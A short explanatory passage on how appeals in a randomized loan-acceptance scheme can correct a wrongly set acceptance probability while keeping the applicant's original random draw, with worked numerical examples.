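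An appeal should correct mistakes without granting a new draw. If every rejected applicant could draw again, someone with a 0.7 chance of acceptance would succeed with probability 0.91, and people gaming the system would also get a second chance. The reviewer can instead correct the acceptance probability and keep the number originally drawn. If the lender overlooked part of an applicant's income and the probability should have been 0.9, an applicant who drew 0.82 would now be accepted, because 0.82 is below 0.9. An applicant who drew 0.95 would still be rejected, but could verify that the lender had used the right probability and had not changed the draw.
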